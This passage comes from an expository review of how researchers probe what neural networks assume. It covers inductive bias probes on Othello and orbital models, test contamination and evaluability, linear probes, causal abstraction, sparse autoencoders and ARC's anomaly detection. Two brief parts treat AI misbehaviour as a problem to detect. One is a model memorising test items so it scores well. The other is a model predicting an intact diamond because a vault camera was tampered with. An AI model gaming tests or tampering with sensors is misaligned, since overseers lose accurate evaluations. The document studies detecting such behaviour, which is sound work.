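| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 | 0.468 | 0.896 |

The scores on the line were high with two positions and fell as the number of positions grew. Pretraining still improved both scores for every network except the transformer, whose R-IB rose while its D-IB fell. In Othello, pretraining raised R-IB for four of the five networks but lowered D-IB for all of them. The pretrained networks therefore treated more inputs alike, whether or not the inputs shared a board.

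Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves, which would be enough for the task they were pretrained on. Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often predicted one with some wrong tiles but the right legal moves. They also compared D-IB between pairs with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. In Othello, it was between 0.46 and 0.55 for different boards with the same legal moves, and between 0.61 and 0.80 for boards with different legal moves. D-IB was lower for pairs with the same legal moves in every network, both in Othello and on the line.

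This supports the idea, but part of the gap may simply reflect other similarities between positions with the same legal moves. On the line, the three inner positions allow the same moves and are also close together. Pairs of positions with the same legal moves are 1.3 steps apart on average, and other pairs are 2.3 steps apart, so a network that treated nearby positions alike would show a gap too. Othello boards with the same legal moves may also have more tiles in common than other boards.

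The paper's published results do not support its claim that networks with better probe scores perform better on new tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained the Othello networks to predict three facts about the board, such as whether black or white has more tiles. They combined each network's two probe scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and reported its correlation with accuracy on each task as 0.477, 0.653 and 0.960, omitting the sign. The published scores of all ten networks, pretrained and untrained, give correlations of about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse. The untrained RNN has by far the highest ratio because its scores, 0.228 and 0.990, are close to those from random guessing, and dividing by 1 − 0.990 makes the ratio very large. The correlations stay negative without that network. Pretraining did improve accuracy on all three tasks for every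 kind of network, so it provided something useful that this ratio doesn't measure.

### Design choices behind the orbital failure

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the transformer's failure with forces to three design choices. The first is dividing space into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide. Each bin starts with its own random list of 768 numbers. Before training, the lists of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of distant bins, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

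It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues fitted a straight-line relation between the learned lists of numbers and the true coordinates, the fit accounted for 86% of the variation in the coordinates (R² = 0.86). For coordinates spread evenly over 100 AU, that leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, which is more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map cannot calculate distances, and so cannot calculate gravity. However, this network predicted positions very accurately, so it must recover finer locations in some way that a straight-line fit misses. They acknowledge that the map could be stored in a nonlinear form.

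In smaller experiments with points moving back and forth along a line, the map improved with more data and fewer bins. Under the fitted formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. But very few bins would make predictions too coarse, so the best number is a compromise.

Using the coordinates themselves as inputs, with no bins, makes the map unnecessary but causes another problem. The network predicts a long path by feeding each prediction back in as the next input, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues fixed the problem by adding random noise to past positions during training, while still asking for the correct next position:

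$$L=\sum_i\big\|r_{i+1}-f(r_i+\sigma\varepsilon_i,\dots,r_0+\sigma\varepsilon_0)\big\|^2$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the position at step *i*, *f* is the network, the *ε<sub>i</sub>* are random draws from a bell curve, and *σ* sets the amount of noise. The network then learns to predict well from slightly wrong histories. Moderate noise (*σ* = 0.1) worked best for orbits with semi-major axes between 0.5 and 2. With the best settings for each method, continuous coordinates beat bins at every amount of training data tested. Without noise, continuous coordinates could lose to bins when data were plentiful, which agrees with the earlier finding.

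The third design choice is the context length, the number of past positions the network receives. Newton's law needs only a planet's position and velocity, and two successive positions give both. Liu and colleagues therefore varied the context length and looked for two sets of quantities inside the network. The table shows how well linear fits recovered them.

| Context length | Shape and orientation of the ellipse, R² | Force, R² |
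|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | About 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 positions | About 0.9 | About 0.999 |

They interpret the long-context network as fitting an ellipse to the past path and continuing it, as Kepler might have, and the short-context network as working from forces, as in Newton's account. The long-context network made better long-range predictions because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. An engineer choosing between these networks by prediction error would therefore pick the one whose internals are less like Newton's law.

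The force result may not carry over to the original problem. Liu and colleagues used a single planet orbiting a central body of fixed mass, so force depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varied tenfold. A network can work out a planet's velocity from two positions, but it would need at least a third to work out how strongly the star pulls on the planet. In addition, the evidence for the two kinds of network comes from their internal representations, so it doesn't establish that the short-context network would pass the inductive bias probe.

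Other changes to training may improve a network's force predictions even if the bins stay. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the 7,000 bins and changed other parts of the training. They fine-tuned each network with 25 force labels per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular. The plain network averaged 0.337. A network that received positions relative to the star and learned to predict how its representation of a planet changes from one moment to the next averaged 0.544. These averages correspond to angles of about 70 and 57 degrees, so even the better network was far from Newton's law. It was the best of nine designs at predicting force directions, but another design forecast ordinary orbits more accurately. The force results come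 from one pretraining run per design, so some of the difference could be chance.

### Whether fine-tuning hides what a model had learned

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning changes what it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbital experiment with a transformer of the same size and tried several methods of obtaining the force. They tested each method on 50 sets of orbits generated under conditions outside the pretraining range.

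| How they obtained the force | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear fit to the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear fit to the unchanged transformer's internal values | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning only the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole transformer | 0.05 |

On this evidence, the pretrained transformer contained much information about forces, and fine-tuning destroyed most of it. Changes in the deeper layers weakened the encoding of a planet's speed and distance but not of its mass. The result is broadly consistent with the R² of about 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found for force with long contexts. But even before fine-tuning, the transformer did not yield Newton's law. The formula recovered from its internal values contained a 1/*r*² term plus a remainder, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/*r*² by both masses.

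Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data. Every planet in our solar system orbits the same star, so the star's mass never varied, although it had varied widely in pretraining. Force still depends on distance when the mass is fixed, but Vafa and colleagues had also scaled the forces so that the strongest in each orbit had size 1. On a nearly circular orbit like the Earth's, the scaled force stays between about 0.94 and 1, so a network can predict it well while ignoring distance. This objection doesn't apply to Vafa and colleagues' test with 9,000 simulated systems, in which the stars' masses varied and the forces were unscaled. The comparison in the table isolates the effect of fine-tuning only if the linear fit and the fine-tuned transformer learned from the same labelled orbits.

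Fine-tuning can mislead in the other direction too. Internò and colleagues trained networks to predict simulated supernova explosions, but the networks predicted them poorly. A linear fit to one network's internal values gave the gas's internal energy with an average error of 140%. After full fine-tuning, the error was 18%. Someone who saw only the second figure might credit pretraining with accuracy that came from fine-tuning.

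Comparison with untrained networks in the Othello experiment guards against this mistake. The untrained transformer's R-IB was 0.708 and the pretrained one's was 0.703, so pretraining did not measurably improve that score. The amount of fine-tuning data had a much larger effect. As Vafa and colleagues raised it from 10 examples to 500, the pretrained transformer's R-IB fell from 0.862 to 0.578 and its D-IB rose from 0.363 to 0.853. Some of the rise in D-IB is expected, because ten examples leave many boards unlabelled. But a network that sorted inputs by board would keep a high R-IB however many examples it was fine-tuned on.

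*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, an older paper on language models, helps explain how a network can contain information and still not use it. It reports that which features a fine-tuned model relies on depends on how easily it can extract each one compared with the others. The model can use an easy feature instead of a harder one, even when a separate program could read the harder one from the model's internal values. For example, a digit reader might contain everything needed to recognise a 7 by its shape and still rely on stroke thickness after fine-tuning, if thickness is easier to extract and fits the examples.

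The two groups disagree partly about which question to answer. Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning algorithm that takes in a dataset and returns a predictor, so fine-tuning is part of what they test. A transformer that loses information about distance during fine-tuning does have a bias away from Newton's law under that procedure. Internò and colleagues want to know what the model retains from pretraining. The behavioural result is the relevant one for someone who will fine-tune the whole model before using it. It can't be transferred to someone who will keep the model fixed and add a small program that reads its internal values, because the same pretrained weights can lead to different assumptions depending on how they are adapted.

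### Who supplies the candidate

The probe compares a model with states that the researcher has chosen. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use for discovering which states a model uses. A low score is evidence against the chosen states but doesn't identify better ones, so they had to think of their second candidate, the legal-moves hypothesis, themselves.

For distinct states, the choice of description matters less, because R-IB and D-IB depend only on whether two inputs share a state. Othello tiles can be described as black and white or as "mine" and "yours" without changing the result, as long as the same inputs belong together. The description does matter in the orbital version, because the synthetic outputs were weighted sums of masses, positions and velocities, which are simple functions of Newton's variables. If a network organised orbits by the shape of their ellipses,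 as the long-context networks seem to, these outputs would be complicated functions of its variables. It could then score badly even if it had all the information needed to work out the same state. Running the probe with Kepler's variables as a second candidate would help to distinguish a network that uses different variables from one with no coherent representation of orbits.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, expects such mismatches to be common. He argues that deep networks often capture real regularities, but represent them in variables unlike the ones a scientist would choose, and in many local pieces instead of a few general principles. He calls this fractured understanding. If he is right, many networks will do badly on a probe built from textbook variables, but the bad score won't show whether they would fail on the tasks their users care about.

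A low R-IB can still be useful to someone who has the wrong suspicion or none. Suppose an engineer worries that a digit reader has hidden assumptions, and takes the ten digits as her states. She assigns random labels to the digits, fine-tunes the reader on a few examples, and repeats this many times. If thick 1s and thin 1s often get different predictions, R-IB drops, and she learns that something other than the digit influences the reader, even if she never suspected stroke thickness. She can then examine the pairs of same-digit images that got different predictions to find out how they tend to differ. The method would miss the influence of stroke thickness if all her 7s were thick and all her other digits thin, because no two images of the same digit would then differ in thickness.

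### From small networks to frontier models

The orbital transformer had 109 million parameters and was trained only on coordinates. *The Algorithmic Bridge's Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling it a foundation model, since the term is meant for large models trained on a great deal of data for many uses. Unlike the orbital transformer, a language model trained on physics textbooks has been given a statement of Newton's law, but that doesn't show that it applies the law to unfamiliar data.

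Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three leading models of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these models and considered the full probe too expensive, so they put the data in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the strength at the rest. The prompt placed the sun at the origin but did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were simpler than the orbital transformer's but also wrong.

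The prompt contained enough information to solve the task. In the published example, multiplying the given number by the squared distance from the sun gives about 0.0212 at both labelled positions, as an inverse-square law requires. A model that tried this law could have filled in every missing value. But the experiment used only five systems per model and was not repeated over many datasets, so it provides little evidence about what these models assume in general, and newer models may do better. A model could also fail for several reasons, such as misreading a long list of numbers or not attempting any calculation. Freeborn leaves language models out of his account for a similar reason. He would first ask whether a model understands language, and then whether that understanding extends to the world the language describes, because the two questions need different evidence.

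Other results for language models are mixed. Vafa and colleagues cite Yan, Chen and Cho (2025), who found that language models make inconsistent predictions when the same molecule appears in different notations. Two notations for one molecule are two inputs in the same state, so this is the kind of failure that R-IB measures. Vafa and colleagues also cite Treutlein and colleagues (2024), who found that language models can infer a fact from scattered hints in their training data and then use it in other tasks. This is closer to what a model with the right states would do.

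The molecule test needs neither fine-tuning nor access to a model's weights. The tester prompts the model with two descriptions of one situation and compares the answers. A model that always gives the same answer would pass, so the tester also needs pairs of situations with different correct answers. Without fine-tuning on random labels, however, the results apply only to the questions asked. A model may have learned the answers to familiar questions without sorting other inputs by the same states.

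## What opaque internals and unknown training data take away

A model that answers familiar questions well may have been trained on them. People outside the company that built it can rarely check, because they don't have the training data. They usually can't interpret the model's internal representations either, even when they have all its weights. Engineers therefore lose two kinds of evidence about what the model assumes.

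### Test questions the model may have seen

The test error of Le Cun's digit reader was informative because the test digits had no influence on the weights. The same is hard to establish for a model trained on much of the internet. A developer may remove a published test from the training text but keep the sources of its questions, and a secret test can leak over time.

Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks what an evaluator can still find out if the model may have seen every test example. The evaluator has the examples, their correct labels and the model's outputs on them. The model can be any function.

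Suppose one digit reader reads every image correctly, and another has memorised the test images and misreads everything else. Their outputs on the test are identical, so the evaluator has to give both the same estimated error rate. Their true error rates differ by the probability that a new image is not in the test set, which for handwriting is nearly 100%, so the estimate is wrong by about 50 percentage points or more for at least one of them. Knowing the right reading of every possible image wouldn't help the evaluator, because she sees each model's answers only on the test.

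The problem is smaller when inputs repeat. Talwar's example is a transit agency's chatbot, which many users will ask for the price of a monthly pass. Its answer matters even if the question occurs many times in its training data. An evaluator who left the question out to avoid contamination would measure less accurately how well the chatbot serves its users.

To make this exact, let *a<sub>t</sub>* be the probability that a new input falls outside the *t* most common inputs:

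$$a_t = 1-\max_{|U|\le t} P(X\in U)$$

Talwar calls a distribution amenable if *a<sub>t</sub>* approaches zero as *t* grows. Any distribution over digital images formally satisfies this because there are only finitely many digital images, so in practice the rate at which *a<sub>t</sub>* falls is what matters.

Under a power law, the *i*-th most common input has a probability proportional to 1/*i<sup>θ</sup>*. With *θ* = 2, the most common input has a probability of 61%, and the 100 most common together account for 99.4%. With *θ* = 1 and a million possible inputs, the probability is spread much more widely. The table compares these cases with word counts that Talwar cites from a collection of Reddit posts with 4.2 billion words, 3.46 million of them distinct.

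| Share left out by the most common | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, *θ* = 2 | 0.06% | 0.006% | 0.0006% |
| Power law, *θ* = 1, a million inputs | 48% | 32% | 16% |
| Words on Reddit | Just over 25% | Just over 7% | Just over 1% |

The argument about the two digit readers gives a general limit. Anyone who estimates accuracy from *t* test examples has an expected error of at least *a<sub>t</sub>*/2 on some model. With 1,000 examples from the second power law, this limit is 24 percentage points.

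When a few inputs do account for most of the probability, evaluation works even if the model was trained on the whole test set. The evaluator splits her examples into two parts. She uses the first to check the model's answers on the common inputs and the second to estimate how often each of those inputs occurs. She then adds up the frequencies of the inputs the model gets wrong, counting any input that appears only in the second part as an error.

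Suppose the *k* most common inputs leave out a probability of *γ*, and there are |*Y*| possible labels. Talwar proves that the estimated error rate is within 3*α* + *γ* of the true one, except with probability 2*δ*, if the number of examples is

$$n=\frac{k}{\alpha}\ln\frac{k}{\delta}+\frac{2}{\alpha^2}\Big(k\ln|Y|+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\Big)$$

For the first power law, with *k* = 100, yes-or-no labels, and *α* and *δ* both equal to 0.01, the formula gives about 1.6 million examples for an estimate within 3.6 percentage points. About 1,800 fresh examples would give the same precision. The difference is so large because a model that has seen the sample could be right on the inputs the sample happens to overrepresent and wrong on those it underrepresents. Talwar shows that the required number does grow in proportion to *k* in the worst case.

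An evaluator can check amenability instead of assuming it. She can find the common inputs in one batch of examples, rank them by frequency in a second, and use a third to measure how often an input falls outside the top *k*. From this she can compute upper and lower limits on the model's error that hold with high probability for any distribution. If inputs rarely repeat, the limits will be far apart, and she will know that she can conclude little about the model from her test.

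Talwar suggests that a moderate number of words might be enough to evaluate a text-to-speech system for English. This works for single words, but sentences seldom repeat, and the pronunciation of "read" depends on the sentence. Talwar also cites a finding that more than 30% of prompts to ChatGPT fall into one of 66 tasks, but a model can answer one prompt correctly and fail on another in the same task. Treating a task as a single input assumes that the model performs about equally well across it, but the theorem allows no assumptions about the model.

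The theorem also considers the worst possible model, but few developers try to build one that is right only on the test. Talwar cites Benjamin Recht and colleagues, who collected new test images in the same way as the old ones. Image classifiers did noticeably worse on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed. So an old test may still show which of two models is better even when it no longer shows how often either is wrong. Those classifiers had not trained on the whole internet, though, and Talwar expects contamination to be a much larger risk for language models.

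### What more access restores

Fresh labelled examples solve the problem completely, but labels are expensive. Talwar therefore considers an evaluator who has old labelled examples and fresh unlabelled inputs, and who can query the model on any input she chooses. Her method requires an assumption about the correct function, and parity functions illustrate how the method works.

A parity function looks at certain bits of its input and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Suppose the correct function *c* is a parity, but nobody has told the evaluator which bits it uses. For any inputs *x* and *r*, write *x* ⊕ *r* for *x* with a bit flipped wherever *r* has a 1. Every parity function satisfies

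$$c(x)=c(x\oplus r)\oplus c(r)$$

where ⊕ between two outputs means adding them and keeping only whether the sum is odd.

Now suppose the model has memorised 1,000 labelled examples, so it makes no errors on them, but computes a wrong parity everywhere else. For each example *x*, the evaluator picks a random *r*, queries the model on *x* ⊕ *r* and *r*, and combines the two outputs. If inputs are long, neither query is likely to be a memorised example, so the combined output is the wrong parity's value at *x*. Two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so about 500 of the 1,000 combined outputs contradict the known labels.

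A self-corrector is a procedure like this, which uses a few other questions to work out what a program's answer at *x* should be. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced self-correctors for testing programs. Talwar proves that a self-corrector for a class of functions lets an evaluator estimate a model's error without fresh labels if the correct function is in the class and the model is close to some function in it.

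An evaluator with unlimited unlabelled inputs still needs enough labels to determine the correct function. For parities, that takes about as many labels as there are input bits. With fewer labels, several parities fit the labelled data, and a model that computes one of them may be always right or wrong half the time.

No known equation relates the readings of different handwritten digits, as one does for parities, but known symmetries allow a weaker test. An engineer who suspects that a reader has memorised its test digits can shift each digit by two pixels and run the reader again. Errors would show a problem but wouldn't prove memorisation, since the reader may only be sensitive to shifts. A reader that also trained on shifted copies could pass without being able to read any other digit. Talwar points to a similar test for multiple-choice questions, in which Yongshuo Zong and colleagues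 shuffled the order of the answers. The accuracy of several models fell significantly, though the correct answers had not changed.

### Reading a quantity from internal values

An engineer who has a model's weights can calculate every step between an input and its output. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that this doesn't settle whether the individual parts of a network represent anything in the world. In a simple regression, each variable corresponds to something measured. By contrast, physicists have simulated fluids with a grid of points that follow simple rules. The grid reproduces large-scale flow, but treating its points as parts of a real fluid would lead to false conclusions. Duede thinks the evidence justifies treating deep networks more like the grid, and that many methods for interpreting them assume a closer correspondence between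 their parts and the world than anyone has established.

The simplest of these methods is the linear probe, which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described in 2016. A researcher collects inputs for which she knows some quantity *q*, such as stroke thickness. She runs the network on them, records the list of internal values *h* at one layer, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

$$\hat q = w\cdot h+b$$

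is as close to *q* as possible. She then checks the fit on other inputs. This check is essential, because a probe that reads 768 values can usually fit any numbers at all to 500 inputs. The linear fits that recovered forces from the orbital transformers were probes of this kind.

A successful probe shows that the quantity can be read from that layer, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a layer has two values, one for stroke thickness and one for digit shape, and the final step multiplies thickness by zero. A probe can read thickness perfectly, but changing that value cannot affect the answer. A probe could even measure the amount of ink from the raw image, before any part of the network has run, by adding up the grey values.

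A probe's failure is ambiguous too, because a linear probe can't find a quantity that the network stores in a nonlinear form. A more powerful probe may itself learn to calculate the quantity from whatever the layer contains. Researchers have proposed remedies such as controlling for how much a probe can memorise, or weighing its accuracy against its complexity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) says the field never settled how powerful a probe should be.

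### Matching a network to an algorithm

Changing a network's internal values and watching the output is a more direct way to find out what the network uses. In causal abstraction, a formal version of this idea, the researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate steps and tests whether changes inside the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes in the algorithm.

One task that Sutter and colleagues used is to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and "Kristi gave it to". The right answer is Juana. Their algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. It then outputs the other person. To test it on a language model, the researcher does the following:

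1. Run the model on this sentence and on another in which the first-named person is the giver, recording the internal values at one layer.
2. Use a reversible function, called an alignment map, to turn each set of values into new variables, some of which she has reserved for the intermediate step.
3. Replace those reserved variables in the first sentence with the ones from the second.
4. Convert the result back into internal values and let the model finish.

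If the model works like the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the model gives the algorithm's answer.

The researcher has to find the alignment map by training it, and most studies allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that, without such a restriction, a suitable map exists between a network and any algorithm that solves the same task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

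- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text or digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different internal values in every layer.
- In every layer, some internal values lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Because the internal values identify the input exactly, a complicated enough map can depend on the input in any way required. For every swap, it can then select internal values that happen to lead to the algorithm's answer. This works for every algorithm, so a perfect match is no evidence for any particular one.

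Such maps can also be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The maps matched the algorithm to models with random weights, which had learned nothing, with 100% accuracy at every size. They also matched it, less accurately, to the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, neither of which had learned the task.

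A researcher can therefore get informative results only by assuming something about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues list three possible assumptions: single units carry the information, directions or flat subspaces carry it, or it can take any form. The third is the safest, but under it the method can't fail, so its success is uninformative. They call this trade-off a dilemma and offer no general way to resolve it.

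### What a sparse autoencoder can find

Probes and swaps need a quantity or an algorithm to look for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't, which makes it attractive to an engineer who has no suspicion in particular. It is a small network trained on the internal representations of a larger one. For a representation *x*, it computes

$$z=g(W^{T}x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=Dz+b_d$$

Here *z* is a longer list than *x* in which most entries are zero, and *x̂* is a reconstruction of *x*. Training makes *x̂* close to *x* and uses either a penalty or a fixed limit to keep few entries of *z* active. Researchers then look at which inputs activate each entry. In one language model, they found an entry that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

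The formula already assumes that a representation is a sum of a few components. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the function *g* adds assumptions about the shape of each concept. Two common choices, ReLU and JumpReLU, make an entry active on one side of a flat boundary, so the entry can pick out a concept cleanly only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else.

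Suppose a digit reader represents thin, medium and thick strokes as three equally common groups in a row. A flat boundary can separate the thin or thick group from the rest, but it can't separate the medium group without including a neighbour. F1, the usual score for such a match, combines the share of an entry's activations that are correct with the share of the concept that the entry catches. The best possible F1 is 0.67 for medium strokes and 1 for thin or thick ones.

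Hindupur and colleagues tested this with clusters of points in two dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a line could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 on one that no line could. A third common type, TopK, always activates the same number of entries, *k*. In another experiment, five concepts varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK captured at least 80% of a concept's variation only when *k* exceeded that concept's number of dimensions, so no small *k* suited all five.

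They also designed an autoencoder, SpaDE, whose entries each respond to the input's distance from a learned point. It reached an F1 of 1 on both clusters in the first experiment, and on several classes of photograph when applied to a real image model's internal representations. SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and they don't claim it is best in general. Their experiments cover only concepts that exclude one another, unlike thick strokes and the digit 7, which can occur together.

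*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a related choice for concepts that form a curve or surface, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. An autoencoder that treats concepts as directions can find a group of directions that together contain the circle. One that treats concepts as points can place landmarks along it. The two autoencoders would represent the same circle with different lists of entries.

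An engineer who finds no entry for stroke thickness therefore can't conclude that her reader ignores it. The reader may store thickness in a form her autoencoder can't isolate. She could train several types of autoencoder and compare them, but they may all share the same wrong assumption.

### Naming the parts

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Learning human preferences* that even if these difficulties disappeared and an engineer had a complete, readable program equivalent to the model, she would still need assumptions to say what the program's parts mean. He distinguishes knowing a system's outputs for every input, knowing the algorithm that produces them, and knowing which parts of the algorithm are its beliefs, its preferences and so on. Many algorithms produce the same outputs, and each is consistent with many ways of labeling its parts.

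A thermostat, for example, holds two numbers, 17 and 20, and turns on the heating because the first is lower. The obvious labels are "belief about the room" for 17 and "preferred temperature" for 20. Every line of the program also fits the swapped labels, under which 17 is the preferred temperature, 20 is the belief about the room, and turning on the heating is a mistake.

Preferring the simplest account helps to choose between algorithms, but Armstrong argues that it fails for labelling an algorithm's parts. One simple labelling calls almost the whole program the "action selector" and reduces beliefs and preferences to wires that pass information along. It is simpler than a sensible labelling because it doesn't have to specify where the parts begin and end.

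Armstrong calls what is missing "structural assumptions". His are claims about a system's parts, whereas those in earlier sections were claims about its inputs, but both play the same role because observation alone does not supply them. One of his examples is that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs. This assumption identifies a thermostat's setting as its preference and the sensor reading as its belief, since the reading changes all day and the setting hardly ever does. The distinction is harder to draw in people because their preferences change with experience, and Armstrong leaves open whether a few such assumptions would be enough.

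Readers of the essay raised two objections. The first was that preferences may be only a summary that an onlooker computes from the program, not a part of it. Armstrong largely accepts this, but replies that some summaries may still be clearer or more useful than others. The second was that dividing a program into parts often makes it simpler to describe. For example, when ice hockey teams switch ends after the first period, the change is easy to describe for someone who has separated what each team wants from how it plays. Armstrong answers that this division seems simple to people because they already have a theory of how minds work, and that only experiments can show whether it is simple for other systems.

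### Explanations that depend on the inputs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to avoid labels by looking for formal explanations of what a model does. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what a camera in a vault will show, including that a diamond will stay in place and look the same. If researchers could explain these predictions, they might detect when the model predicts an untouched diamond for an unusual reason, such as tampering with the camera.

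The model may predict that diamonds stay in vaults because it learned to match reality, where they do. But the weights alone determine what the model predicts for each input, so Christiano expects that the prediction can be explained using the weights and the properties of the inputs, without mentioning training.

Those properties matter more when explaining why the model succeeds. The weights of the digit reader with the felt-pen habit explain why it answers 7 when strokes are thick, but not why that answer is usually right in Buffalo. An engineer who has never heard of the business customer behind the habit could understand every step of the computation without knowing why it is accurate, or that it will stop being accurate when the customer changes pens. She could look for the customer in the training data if she had it.

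ARC's writings acknowledge difficulties of this kind. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* says the natural candidate for the main technical risk in ARC's plan is finding specific enough explanations. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* concedes that the approach can't fully explain why an AI is highly accurate on a set of tasks, and that combining explanations with empirical regularities still raises conceptual problems. One of ARC's researchers describes a later plan to detect structure as training adds it to a model, and to use this to estimate how the model will behave. This plan still requires somebody to supply a description of the relevant inputs.

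### Combining interventions with behavioural tests

Some accounts of a model are still better than others. An account that has to predict the effects of changes inside the model, as well as its behaviour on new inputs, can fail in more ways, so passing is stronger evidence. Sutter and colleagues' own experiments with the 410-million-parameter Pythia model show how much such tests can rule out.

They followed the model through training and found that it began to complete the sentences correctly only after about 3,000 steps. They also swapped its internal values using maps of different complexity. A nonlinear map with eight layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, so its success can't be evidence of anything the model had learned. A linear map came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with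 the model's own.

Another check tested the maps on names that were not in their training data. Their accuracy was low, which suggests they had learned facts about particular names instead of a general pattern in the model. A researcher who required a map to fail on untrained models and work on new names would have rejected the misleading matches.

The linear result favours the idea that the trained model stores the pattern along directions, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so it may have learned part of the task itself. And because the researchers supplied the algorithm, the experiment, like the inductive bias probe, could rule out their candidate without revealing a better one.

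For the digit reader, the same approach would start with a probe for stroke thickness. The engineer could change the internal values along the direction the probe finds, and separately thicken the strokes in the images. If both changes turn 1s into 7s, and equally large changes along random directions do not, she has good evidence that the digit reader relies on thickness. She can then collect new envelopes from people who write with thick pens and check whether it misreads their 1s. These images could not have been in the training data, even if she doesn't know what that data was.
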